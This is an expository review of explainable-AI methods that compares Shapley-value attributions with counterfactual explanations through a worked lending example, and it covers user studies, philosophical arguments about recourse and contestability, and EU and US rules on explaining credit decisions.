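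But the implausible combinations matter for at least one practical decision. Analysts often drop a feature from a model because its average Shapley value is close to zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that this is safe if the analyst calculates and averages the values over an artificial population in which every feature varies independently. For the lender, that population would include people at (40, 20) and (100, 4). The two definitions give the same values there because the features are independent, but most of the inputs are off-manifold. So an analyst who wants this guarantee has to query the model on combinations of features that no real applicant has.

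A more basic criticism is that observational values may not be a good guide to the world either. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, glucose is

85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise

Suppose the test shows 125. For a patient who ate 10 units of carbohydrate, the formula predicts 89 without diabetes and 129 with it, so diabetes is likely. For a patient who ate 100 units, it predicts 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so the breakfast explains the result. So at a given glucose level, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and the observational values for carbohydrates count against diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent in this example. They are associated only among patients with the same glucose level, because both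 affect it, which statisticians call collider bias. Someone who mistook this association for an effect of breakfast on diabetes might recommend large breakfasts.

Martin and Haufe's solution is to observe the feature of interest and set the others by intervention, which correctly gives carbohydrates no importance for diabetes. Unlike Janzing and colleagues, they mean intervening on the real features rather than on the model's inputs, so their method requires a causal diagram of the world, which data alone generally can't provide. Chen and colleagues' gene experiment didn't test for this form of the problem, because the simulated drug response had no effect on the genes.

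The example also shows that a good model can use a feature that doesn't affect the disease. A model that predicts diabetes from both measurements should lower its estimate for a patient who ate a large breakfast, and interventional values would correctly show that it does. Being true to the data can thus mean describing which features are informative or what causes what, and observational values do only the first.

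Sometimes nobody outside a company can query its model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, consider a loan applicant rejected by a proprietary system. Their method learns from artificial datasets with known Shapley values, then estimates attributions for a new dataset from the inputs and predictions alone. They call being true to the data "the only coherent target" here, because models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. This is correct, and the three lending rules are an example. But the applicant in their introduction wants to know which factors contributed most to the decision. If the lender uses rule C, an estimate of what is typical for such data is unlikely to reveal that a low income helped.

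In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant of Shapley values the clearest. This variant fills in each missing feature separately, so it breaks even the dependence among the missing features and goes further off-manifold than the ordinary interventional version. The paper suggests that explanations true to the model may be easier to follow. But a clear explanation can still be misleading, and the ratings don't show whether the analysts understood the model any better.

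## How far does the feature-attribution dispute carry over to counterfactuals?

Observational Shapley values and constrained counterfactuals both depend only on the lender's scores along the line where savings are a fifth of income, so each gives the same result for lending rules A, B and C, which agree everywhere on that line. The table compares both methods with their off-manifold alternatives for the applicant at (40, 8), given an average applicant at (60, 12). Each pair of Shapley values gives income first, then savings.

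| Rule | Interventional values | Smallest one-feature change | Observational values | Constrained counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: income | −20, 0 | (50, 8) | −10, −10 | (50, 10) |
| B: 5 × savings | 0, −20 | (40, 10) | −10, −10 | (50, 10) |
| C: 20 × savings − 3 × income | +60, −80 | (40, 8.5) | −10, −10 | (50, 10) |

Under rule C, the formula for linear models gives interventional values of −3 × (40 − 60) = +60 for income and 20 × (8 − 12) = −80 for savings. The rules differ in their weights, which nobody can recover from scores on the line.

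Frye and colleagues say observational values show how a model depends on the information in each feature, rather than on the feature's place in the formula. On that reading, a value of −10 for savings is right even under rule A, because anyone who knows the applicant saves 8 can work out the score. The constrained counterfactual has a similar defence, because (50, 10) correctly describes the typical person at the approval threshold.

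### Features that the model ignores

Under rule A, savings have no effect on the score, yet the constrained counterfactual raises them from 8 to 10. Observational values violate Sundararajan and Najmi's Dummy axiom in a similar way. A version of the axiom for counterfactuals would require that a counterfactual not change any feature that never affects the model's output.

The closest unconstrained counterfactual always satisfies this version, as long as every change to a feature adds to the distance. If a counterfactual changed an ignored feature, restoring the original value would leave the score the same and bring the counterfactual closer to the person, so it couldn't have been the closest. This argument fails under a manifold constraint because the constraint may forbid restoring the value. For example, restoring savings in (50, 10) gives (50, 8), which is off the line.

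The argument holds if the constraint checks each feature separately and the person's own values satisfy it. Taufiq and colleagues proved their result about unused features in ManifoldShap under the same kind of condition. In both disputes, then, the problem arises when the constraint ties a feature the model ignores to one it uses.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation more strictly, as a set of inputs that changes the decision and is irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of the change would be enough. The move to (50, 10) fails this test under all three rules, because the extra income is enough by itself under rule A and the extra savings are enough under B and C. They also want hypothetical cases to be plausible but leave the meaning of "plausible" to the context.

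The violation is less serious for counterfactuals in one respect. An applicant who responds to the −10 for savings under rule A by saving more gains nothing, but one who makes both changes in (50, 10) gets the loan. The counterfactual is true, but it would be a mistake to infer that both changes are necessary. That mistake can still do harm, because someone who already earns 50 and saves 8 might put off applying for a loan that rule A would approve today.

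### One case or an average of many

An interventional value averages the model's output over artificial cases that the recipient never sees. For this applicant, the calculation combines an income of 40 with savings from 4 to 20, and savings of 8 with incomes from 20 to 100. Under rule C, these cases score from −140 to 280, but the applicant sees only +60 and −80.

The counterfactual (40, 8.5) is a single input, so anyone with access to the model can enter it and see a score of 50. Applicants rarely have this access, but a regulator could run the check for them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that counterfactuals in general can be checked this way, but that the check doesn't necessarily reveal anything about causes outside the computer.

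An attribution is an average, so the model's behaviour far from the applicant can change it. Suppose the lender changes rule A to add 100 points for anyone with an income above 80 and savings below 10. Nobody in its data fits that description, and the applicant's closest counterfactual is still (50, 8). But a quarter of the incomes that the calculation combines with savings of 8 now get the bonus. The interventional value for income moves from −20 to −32.5, and the value for savings moves from 0 to +12.5. The new savings value is a correct average, but it is irrelevant to any change this applicant is likely to make.

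Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change, so a tiny quirk near the applicant can determine the result. If rule A accidentally gave a score of 50 to incomes between 42 and 42.1, as in the earlier example, the closest counterfactual would fall from an income of 50 to 42, while the interventional value of income would move only from −20 to −20.01. Frye and colleagues' complaint about uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold therefore applies to both methods, but attributions are more sensitive to large regions far from the applicant and counterfactuals to small ones nearby.

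In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on attribution methods that meet two conditions. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score. Second, if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's function and distribution. Interventional Shapley values meet both conditions. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only these attributions has no guarantee of beating random guessing on questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the score.

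This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead people. However, the same paper reports failures in tests on eight standard datasets. Observational values fall outside the theorem because they give credit to savings under rule A. The table shows that they do no better here, since raising income alone raises the score under rule A, leaves it unchanged under B and lowers it under C.

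Rule C also shows how easily people can misread an interventional value. Income gets +60, but raising income lowers the score. The value is positive because the applicant earns less than average and rule C rewards low incomes. With a linear rule, a reader who knows the average can recover the weight by dividing 60 by −20, the applicant's income minus the average, but this doesn't work for models in general. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model repeatedly, and a counterfactual search is one way to do that.

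### Why realizability matters more for counterfactuals

Feature attribution uses artificial cases only as steps in a calculation, and the usual worry is just that the model's output for them may be erratic or irrelevant. A counterfactual is itself the explanation, and people read it as a target. Telling an applicant who earns 40 to save 45 is therefore bad advice, even if the model's score for (40, 45) is reliable.

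This gives supporters of restricted counterfactuals an argument that supporters of observational values largely lack. But it applies only to states the person can't reach, not to rare ones such as (50, 8).

### What the LendingClub experiment shows about counterfactuals

Chen and colleagues concluded from their loan experiment that applicants need explanations that are true to the model. The experiment didn't involve counterfactuals, so it isn't evidence for leaving them unconstrained. It reset features to their averages, with no approval threshold and no search for the smallest change that would secure approval. Under rule A, the first reset would take the applicant to (60, 8), with £10,000 more income than approval requires.

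Resetting one feature at a time also assumes answers to much of what the two sides dispute about counterfactuals, such as whether applicants could change one feature without changing the others, and whether a lender would still approve them afterwards.

The result also doesn't transfer because a constrained search checks that each counterfactual would change the model's decision, and the calculation of observational values includes no such check. Observational values can therefore credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Under rule B, an applicant who sees −10 for income and earns more gains nothing. A constrained search accepts (50, 10) only if the lender's rule approves it, so an applicant who reaches that point gets the loan.

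The experiment therefore supports interventional over observational attributions for choosing which entry to edit first, but it doesn't show whether counterfactuals should be constrained to the data manifold. A fair test would give some applicants constrained counterfactuals and similar applicants unconstrained ones, then record which changes they managed to make and whether the lender approved their applications.

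### Methods that combine counterfactuals and Shapley values

Several methods combine feature attribution with counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) introduces CF-SHAP, which replaces the general population in the interventional calculation with a set of counterfactuals for the person. CF-SHAP can use any counterfactuals, but the experiments used the 100 nearest training cases that had received the other decision, so every comparison case was real. However, CF-SHAP still fills in missing features by pasting values from these cases into the person's record, and the resulting records can be off-manifold.

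For the lending applicant, take (50, 10) as the only comparison case. CF-SHAP then gives these values:

| Rule | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −10 |
| C | +30 | −40 |

The constrained counterfactual is the same under all three rules, but the attributions built on it differ, because calculating them also requires the model's outputs at (50, 8) and (40, 10). Because the comparison case is nearby, the irrelevant bonus for people who earn above 80 and save below 10 doesn't affect the attributions under rule A, which are −10 and 0 with or without it. CF-SHAP uses realistic data to choose the comparison and off-manifold queries to explain the model, which seems better than applying one principle to both steps.

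Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP on home equity, LendingClub and wine-quality data. They simulated people changing a few of the features that counted against them, in the direction the explanation suggested, until the model's decision changed. CF-SHAP led to smaller changes more often than interventional Shapley values based on the whole training set, on cases with the other label, or on cases with the other prediction. The changed cases also tended to be closer to real ones.

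Some of CF-SHAP's advantage may come from better directions rather than better Shapley values. It used directions specific to each person, while the other methods used one fixed direction per feature, based on correlations in the training data. All the methods were interventional, so the experiment supports choosing a relevant comparison group but doesn't test interventional against observational values.

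*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) uses interventional Shapley values to remove unnecessary changes from counterfactuals. Its method, COLA, takes counterfactuals from any existing search and matches them to people to keep the total distance small. It then calculates Shapley values against the matched counterfactuals and keeps a limited number of the proposed changes. On four datasets, COLA achieved the counterfactuals' full effect on the model's output with 26% to 45% of the original changes. Versions that calculated Shapley values against the training set never achieved the full effect in this comparison.

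If COLA starts from (50, 10) and may keep only one change, it returns (50, 8) under rule A and (40, 10) under rule B. It removes the change to the ignored feature, but the result is off-manifold. You et al. prove that COLA's result is at least as close to the person as the matched counterfactual was, but this doesn't guarantee that it resembles a real case.

Another problem is that COLA ignores the signs of the Shapley values. It selects changes at random, with probabilities proportional to the size of the values. Under Rule C, where the values are +30 and −40, it would raise income three times in seven, and each time that would cut the applicant's score to 10. Users would need to check the final case against the model.

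Other methods divide the change in score from a person to their counterfactual among the features. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) does this by querying the model on mixtures of the two. For the lending applicant, these mixtures stay within the rectangle with opposite corners at (40, 8) and (50, 10), so the method avoids remote cases such as (100, 8) but still queries the model off the line.

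The main contribution of Aumann-SHAP is its treatment of features that interact. If a score contains the term x₁ × x₂² and both features go from 0 to 1, ordinary Shapley values split the resulting increase equally. Aumann-SHAP divides each feature's change into small steps and treats every step as a separate player, so the shares approach one third for x₁ and two thirds for x₂ as the steps get smaller. On German Credit, a standard lending dataset, this changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. Like CF-SHAP, the method explains how the model responds to edited inputs, and it can start from either a constrained or an unconstrained counterfactual.

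*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) works in the other direction, deriving attributions from sets of counterfactuals and giving more credit to features that change more often. Albini and colleagues object that this can credit features the model ignores because they are correlated with features it uses. Under rule A, this would happen with constrained counterfactuals, which always change savings, so savings would get as much credit as income. Savings would get no credit from the closest unconstrained counterfactuals, which never change it. A manifold constraint can therefore turn an attribution that is true to the model into one that reflects the data.

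Mothilal and colleagues also use counterfactuals to test other attributions, assuming for simplicity that features can change independently. They let a search change only the features that an attribution method ranks highly, or only the others, and count the counterfactuals it finds. On census income data and German Credit, the search found more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. This is a useful warning against reading a ranking as a list of things to change. But the count can include changes that nobody would recommend. Under rule C, for example, the applicant could get the loan by cutting their income to £36,600.

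## Do people learn more from plausible or from closest counterfactuals?

In an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues, people who got the closest counterfactuals ended up doing better than people who got plausible ones. The researchers had expected plausible counterfactuals to be more useful, as supporters of a manifold constraint often do.

### Feeding imaginary aliens

Players in an online game looked after a pack of ten aliens. In each of 12 rounds they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on their choice. After every second round, players saw their last two choices and what would have worked better. Half were shown the closest counterfactual, and the other half were shown one restricted to the model's training cases, which was the study's version of a plausibility constraint.

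The pack grew faster with more leaves of plant 2, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. A decision tree, a model that predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, learned this rule from artificial data and set the growth rate in the game.

Kuhl and colleagues predicted that players who repeatedly saw typical cases would understand the data better, so the plausible group would grow larger packs, decide faster, and know more about which plants mattered. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 26 under rules set in advance, mostly for rushing, failing attention checks or giving the same answer throughout. That left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

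The closest group did better than the plausible group towards the end of the game. The gap between the groups varied with the round (p = .017) and reached 1.10 standard deviations in round 12. But the interaction between group and round was small (partial eta squared = 0.029), explaining about 3% of the variation that the other factors did not. Over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .112). Both groups got faster at choosing by about the same amount.

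The survey after the game found no significant differences either:

| Average score | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements about which plants were relevant, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Correct judgements about which plants were irrelevant, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Agreement that the feedback helped | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Agreement that they could use the feedback | 3.78 | 3.61 |

Guessing would give 2.5 correct judgements on each of the two questions about plants. The plausible group beat this on both, but the closest group beat it only for irrelevant plants. This is weak evidence that plausible feedback taught players more about the rule, even though that group played worse. When the two groups were compared directly, there was no reliable difference.

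### How solid is the result?

The growth rate multiplies the existing pack, so small differences in play compound. A pack of ten aliens that grows by 10% a round reaches 31 after 12 rounds, and one that grows by 5% reaches 18. The gap is half an alien after the first round and 13 after the last, even though neither player has improved. A widening gap therefore shows that the closest group chose better, but not that they learned faster.

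The evidence also depends heavily on the last round. Kuhl and colleagues report a difference in round 11 too (p = .012), but they don't seem to have corrected for testing 12 rounds. The usual correction would raise that p-value to about .14. The difference in round 12 would remain significant.

The study also excluded more players with plausible feedback (16 of 50) than with closest feedback (10 of 50). One rule removed people who kept repeating the same choice without improving, which unhelpful feedback might cause. That rule removed only four people, so it probably didn't produce the result, but the sample is small and I would want to see a replication. Kuhl and colleagues also call for larger follow-up studies.

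### Plausible feedback asked for bigger changes

Even if the result holds, plausibility may not have caused it, because the plausible counterfactuals also suggested larger changes to the players' choices than the closest ones did.

Suppose a player chooses five leaves of plant 2, none of plant 4 and two of plant 5. The closest counterfactual adds only one leaf of plant 4, which is enough to fix the problem. If that combination is missing from the training set, the plausible counterfactual may add the leaf and also change plants 1 and 3, so the player can't tell which change mattered. This might explain why the group shown closest counterfactuals did better, but then they should also have been better at naming the relevant plants, and they weren't. Kuhl and colleagues suggest other explanations, that larger differences may be harder to understand and that a near miss may motivate people to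 try harder.

The training set was also an odd stand-in for a data manifold. The full artificial dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, but Kuhl and colleagues trained the model on a random sample that could include at most a third of the combinations, so that closest and plausible counterfactuals would differ. Combinations missing from the sample were treated as off-manifold, even though they were no less realistic than those in it. A density threshold like Artelt and Hammer's would probably have allowed most of the closest counterfactuals, because the sampled cases were spread roughly evenly over the whole space.

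So the experiment is better evidence about restricting counterfactuals to training cases, and about larger changes, than about manifold constraints in general. To separate the effect of plausibility from that of the size of the change, an experiment could show players counterfactuals that require equally large changes, some typical of the data and some not. The features in the data would need to depend on each other, as income and savings do.

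### From aliens to loans and medicine

Kuhl and colleagues chose aliens so that nobody would bring useful knowledge or misconceptions to the task. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduces the game and reports that players who got counterfactuals did better than those who got no explanation. It also warns against generalising beyond the purpose and audience of a particular study.

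Loan applicants differ from the players in three ways that matter to the dispute. First, applicants know roughly how income and savings go together. An applicant told to aim for (50, 10) may realise that the extra savings come with the higher income, whereas players had no way to tell which changes were incidental. Second, applicants can't change their circumstances at will. Players could make every change in the game without affecting the other plants, so the game didn't test the complaint that off-manifold advice may be impossible to follow. Third, players had six rounds of feedback to learn from, while an applicant may get one letter.

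A doctor knows more about which symptoms and test results occur together than a player in the alien-keeping game knows about aliens, and so might dismiss an odd counterfactual that the player would accept. We can't tell from the game whether constraining counterfactuals to the data manifold would therefore help doctors or only make the explanations more persuasive to them.

In an earlier experiment with a simulated app for insulin advice, counterfactuals helped users identify the factor behind the app's advice, according to Kuhl and colleagues. But Delaney and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, point out that the users became no better at predicting the right answer in new cases, and that they followed the app even when it was wrong. The experiment did not compare constrained with unconstrained counterfactuals, but it suggests caution about what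 counts as learning, because it shows that people can name the right factor without making better judgements. The alien keepers with the closest feedback did roughly the reverse.

The game shows only that constraining counterfactuals to be more typical of the training data doesn't automatically make them more instructive. Anyone who claims that the constraint helps applicants or patients learn needs evidence from those groups.

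### Similar to the actual case, or typical of real ones?

Kuhl and colleagues explain their result partly by distinguishing statistical plausibility, the kind discussed so far, from psychological plausibility. A counterfactual is psychologically plausible if people find it a believable alternative to what happened, and they may find it more believable the more it resembles the actual case. The emphasis on similarity goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactual statements in terms of the possible worlds most similar to our own. Kuhl and colleagues also cite experiments in which people judged an imagined event more plausible the more similar it seemed to the real one.

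The counterfactual most similar to a person's situation may not be the most typical one. For the applicant at (40, 8), the point (50, 8) is closer to their actual life because it leaves savings unchanged, but (50, 10) is more typical of people with that income. Someone who has never heard of savings can judge only the similarity. The alien keepers were in this position because every diet seemed equally likely to them, so the closest counterfactuals may have seemed more plausible to them. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the study didn't ask players how plausible they found the feedback.

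Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that psychological plausibility involves more than similarity. Other psychologists connect it with how easily people can imagine an event, how likely they think it is, or how well it fits what they already know. Delaney and colleagues think psychologists more commonly understand it as fit with prior knowledge, which is much closer to statistical plausibility. The gap between psychological and statistical plausibility may therefore shrink as people learn more about a domain, which is another reason not to extend the result to experts.

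Statistical plausibility can also take the actual person into account. In an example from *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025), a user would not have been recommended *Kill Bill* if they had given *Pulp Fiction* either one star or three. The paper calls the three-star version more plausible because it is more likely given the user's other attributes. For example, a user who loves similar films probably wouldn't have given *Pulp Fiction* one star.

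### When people make the counterfactuals

Studies usually ask people to judge counterfactuals, but Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce them. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. The students saw both the network's label and the correct one, and edited each image to help the network classify it correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest changes possible. In a pilot, five other people edited 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as bicycles and pizzas.

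Four algorithms produced counterfactuals for the same images. One was Wachter and colleagues' search, and the other three, including REVISE, used autoencoders to keep the counterfactuals near the data.

People made larger changes to the digits than every algorithm except REVISE, whose changes were about as large or larger, depending on the distance measure. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but still larger ones than the algorithms that aim for small changes. People also moved the images towards typical examples of the correct class. For instance, when the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, they added rotor blades. By a measure of similarity based on the network's gradients, the human edits were closer to these typical examples than any algorithm's were.

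The results were less clear on other measures of how typical the images were. On the digits, the human edits scored best on how well they could stand in for real training examples, but one of the autoencoder methods came within a percentage point. REVISE did much better than people on a measure of whether an image is an outlier.

The students' apparent preference for typical counterfactuals doesn't necessarily contradict the alien experiment. They were repairing an image whose correct label they knew, so they had good reason to make a five look more like a five. They also presumably didn't know where the network's decision boundary lay, so to be safe they had to change the image more than an algorithm would, since an algorithm can stop as soon as the label changes.

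Delaney and colleagues also averaged all the human edits of each image before comparing them with the algorithms' output. Averaging can't exaggerate the size of the edits, because the average image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average. But it could make the edits look more typical by smoothing away individual quirks. So the evidence that people make large edits is stronger than the evidence that they move towards typical examples.

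Most importantly, nobody in this experiment had to learn from a counterfactual. The paper concludes from people's drawings that they prefer explanations based on typical examples. But someone who draws a very clear five when asked to correct an image might still learn more about the network from the smallest change that alters its output.

### Recent studies in more familiar domains

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to see constrained or unconstrained counterfactuals in a familiar domain and then measured what they learned. The most similar recent studies measured what people prefer, and their results suggest that neither closeness nor typicality is a good guide by itself.

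Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people to imagine that a lender had rejected them and to choose between two ways of getting approved. In a pilot, 20 participants chose the option with the smaller total change only about 64% of the time. The other option was closer by a measure that weighted each feature by how hard the researchers thought it was to change.

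The main study had 41 participants and used each person's choices in one interview to estimate a weight for each feature, based on how hard that person found it to change. In a second interview, participants chose the option closest by their own weights over the option closest without weights 80.2% of the time. They also had limits on what they would change. One participant ruled out raising their income by more than 20% because it would mean changing jobs.

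This supports closest counterfactuals only if the distance reflects the effort required of the particular person. It provides little evidence for or against a manifold constraint, because the researchers generated the applicants' features independently of one another, so there were no unusual combinations to avoid. But the limits that people described were on what they themselves could do, and a density estimate can't supply that information. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, an earlier study by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), also casts doubt on unweighted distance. Choudhury and colleagues report that it found no correlation between how close a suggestion was and how willing people were to accept it.

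*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease with seven standard metrics. One metric measured closeness to the data as the average distance from a counterfactual to its five nearest training cases. Across all three datasets, this distance had almost no correlation with overall ratings (below 0.1 in absolute value), and neither did the counterfactual's distance from the original case.

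The mushroom data showed moderate to strong negative correlations for both distances, which Liedeker and colleagues take to mean that people preferred smaller changes. However, participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). Unless the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis, the negative correlations mean that people preferred larger changes and cases further from the data. The overall correlation is weak either way.

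That weak correlation isn't strong evidence against a constraint, though. All 85 counterfactuals came from a method that steers towards typical examples of the desired class, so people never saw counterfactuals from an unconstrained search. The study also had just 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only large effects.

The survey in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) is better suited to this question because it compared methods that differ in plausibility. It labels one method implausible and another strictly plausible because it picks real cases, and its own method falls in between. The questions used census and German credit data, along with a dataset chosen to test whether causal knowledge affects people's preferences. The researchers expected people to like the strictly plausible counterfactuals best. But this survey also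 measured preferences, which may not show how much people learn. In the alien experiment, players rated the two kinds of feedback about equally but did better with one of them.

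## Does the right choice depend on what the explanation is for?

Wachter and colleagues hoped that one counterfactual could help a person understand, contest and change a decision, but several philosophers now think these aims require different counterfactuals. If so, there may be no general answer to whether counterfactuals should be constrained to the data manifold, just as Chen and colleagues concluded that the right kind of Shapley value depends on the application.

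Constraining advice to the manifold and leaving explanations unconstrained would be too simple a version of this view, mainly because advice needs the constraint less than one might expect.

### Understanding a decision

*From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) argues that recourse is a matter of recommendation rather than explanation. An explanation should show why the model decided as it did, while a recommendation should give the person something to do about it. Telling someone that they would have got the loan if they were younger explains the decision but gives them nothing to act on. Telling them to pay off some debt may be good advice even if debt hardly affected the decision, but in that case they will misunderstand why the bank rejected them.

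Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) give a similar example in *Explanation Hacking*. A bank's model rejects a 65-year-old's loan application, mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been 5 to 10 years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. They think the bank should always give the counterfactual about age, because it contains the main reason, and may add the one about debt and income as a recommendation.

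This argument is convincing about what the bank should disclose, but it doesn't address the manifold constraint. As with race in the law-school data, a manifold constraint could well allow the counterfactual about age, while a rule against changing fixed features would exclude it. Much of the philosophical criticism of recourse is about that rule, and a search can drop the rule while keeping the manifold constraint.

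Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept impossible counterfactuals if the model's training allowed features to combine in impossible ways, and reject them if the developers prevented this. Their test is hard to apply to rule C, the lending rule that computes 20 × savings − 3 × income. The training data contained only people who save a fifth of their income, but the formula can be applied to any combination of income and savings. The applicant's explanation should be (50, 10) if we go by the data and (40, 8.5) if we go by the formula, so the test doesn't settle the original dispute. The formula seems the better guide to understanding this particular rejection, since the lender used it to reject the applicant.

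They also suggest looking for the main reasons by collecting many people's counterfactuals and seeing which features recur, though they leave the method to future work. Under rule C, the closest counterfactual for every rejected applicant on the line adds savings and leaves income alone, so the collection would correctly show that savings is the main reason. Collecting constrained counterfactuals would add no information, because all of these applicants would get (50, 10).

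### Changing a decision

A person who wants a different decision needs a state they can reach and a new decision that will still hold when they get there. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien describe closeness, plausibility and small numbers of changes as proxies for whether the person can reach the state. They borrow a standard from the economist Amartya Sen, whose capability approach judges people's situations by what they are really free to do or be. Two applicants with identical files may differ greatly in what they are free to do. One might have an employer offering extra hours, while the other spends every evening caring for a parent, and neither fact is in the data.

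They also warn against withholding a suggestion because it looks too hard. The system usually has too little information about the person to determine this, and people may think an option is unavailable when it isn't. They would rather offer several options that require different amounts of time and different resources. This is a reason not to use a manifold constraint to filter advice.

They also see nothing wrong, from the user's side, with advice that games the model. By that standard, saving another £500 to reach (40, 8.5) is an excellent recommendation under rule C. A lender may reasonably object, because the extra £500 changes the prediction but does very little for the applicant's ability to repay. But a recommendation that stays on the manifold may not make the applicant a better borrower either.

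The best argument for recommending (50, 10) is that it still works if the lender switches among its three rules. That justifies offering it alongside (40, 8.5), with a note on how long each is likely to work, but it doesn't justify hiding the easier option.

### Contesting a decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an institution revoke its decision. The information doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong, but it must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. They contrast this with recourse, which accepts the current decision and concerns the next one.

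To contest a decision, people need to know what would have happened if they had differed in some respect that the institution shouldn't consider, such as race or sex. For recourse, they need to know what would have happened if they had differed in features they can change. These groups of features rarely overlap, so Huang and Grote conclude that we can't expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes. In one of their examples, an employer's model would have accepted Kenji if he had one more year of experience, which is the smallest change that works. It would also have accepted him if he were white. They argue that he may contest the decision on the ground of race even though that change is larger.

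Huang and Grote make no claim about the manifold, but their argument implies that someone contesting a decision needs to be able to change one feature alone, even if the resulting person is unusual. Kenji's complaint depends on changing his race and holding everything else fixed. If white applicants in the employer's data also tend to have more years of experience, a constrained search might change both features, and the employer could say that the experience made the difference.

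The problem is worse for combinations of features. A model might accept a rejected woman of colour if she were a white man, but not if only her race or only her gender were changed. Checking every combination of changes takes three counterfactuals for two such features and 1,023 for ten yes-or-no features. A density threshold would discard the rarest combinations first, even though ordinary accuracy figures tend to miss how a model treats small groups.

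On the other hand, an institution can dismiss a very strange counterfactual as an accident of extrapolation. Huang and Grote themselves require the dependence on the forbidden feature to be robust enough to justify a review. Kenji's case would be stronger if the decision changed for many ordinary applicants like him. So plausibility should affect how much weight a reviewer gives the evidence, but not whether Kenji gets to see it.

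The lending applicant's complaint under rule C is that they would have got the loan with £3,400 less income. This complaint doesn't fit the division between forbidden and changeable features, because people can change their income and lenders are allowed to consider it.

### Auditing the model

Whether an institution should use a model at all is a separate question, which Huang and Grote call justification. It concerns everyone the model might assess. They place the burden of proof on the developers and the institution, since ordinary applicants can't be expected to test a model's reliability.

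A manifold constraint is least appropriate when the explanation is for auditing a model. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien warn that recourse methods can mask bias by skipping features people can't change. A manifold constraint similarly misses faults in unusual cases. An auditor should search every input that could reach the model in use, and record how far each problematic input lies from the data.

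Auditors may also need explanations in a different form. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) lists nine desirable properties of a counterfactual method and proves that no method can have them all. For instance, a method that always returns a non-empty explanation can't both give the same explanation to everyone who received the same decision and mention only values that the recipient lacks. In the lending case, the applicant who saves £8,000 lacks "savings of £8,500", but another rejected applicant, who earns £42,500, already has them. An auditor might want an explanation that is the same for everyone who was rejected, while an applicant might want one specific to their own case.

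This is good evidence that one explanation can't do everything, but it is not relevant to the manifold constraint, because none of the nine properties concerns whether a counterfactual resembles real data.

### What European and American law require

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions under European data protection law. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her credit standing too low, yet the information the company gave her suggested that it was very good.

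The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people are entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor an account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result.

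That endorses counterfactuals as one suitable form of explanation but leaves open which changes to the data an institution should describe. The emphasis on what the company actually did, and on contesting it, suggests that a constrained counterfactual such as (50, 10) may not be enough alone, because it doesn't show how the lender used the applicant's income. The demand for concise explanations favors constrained counterfactuals, at least over long lists of strange cases.

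In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (wording on its website in late August 2026). A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scores, and may not leave out a principal reason. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

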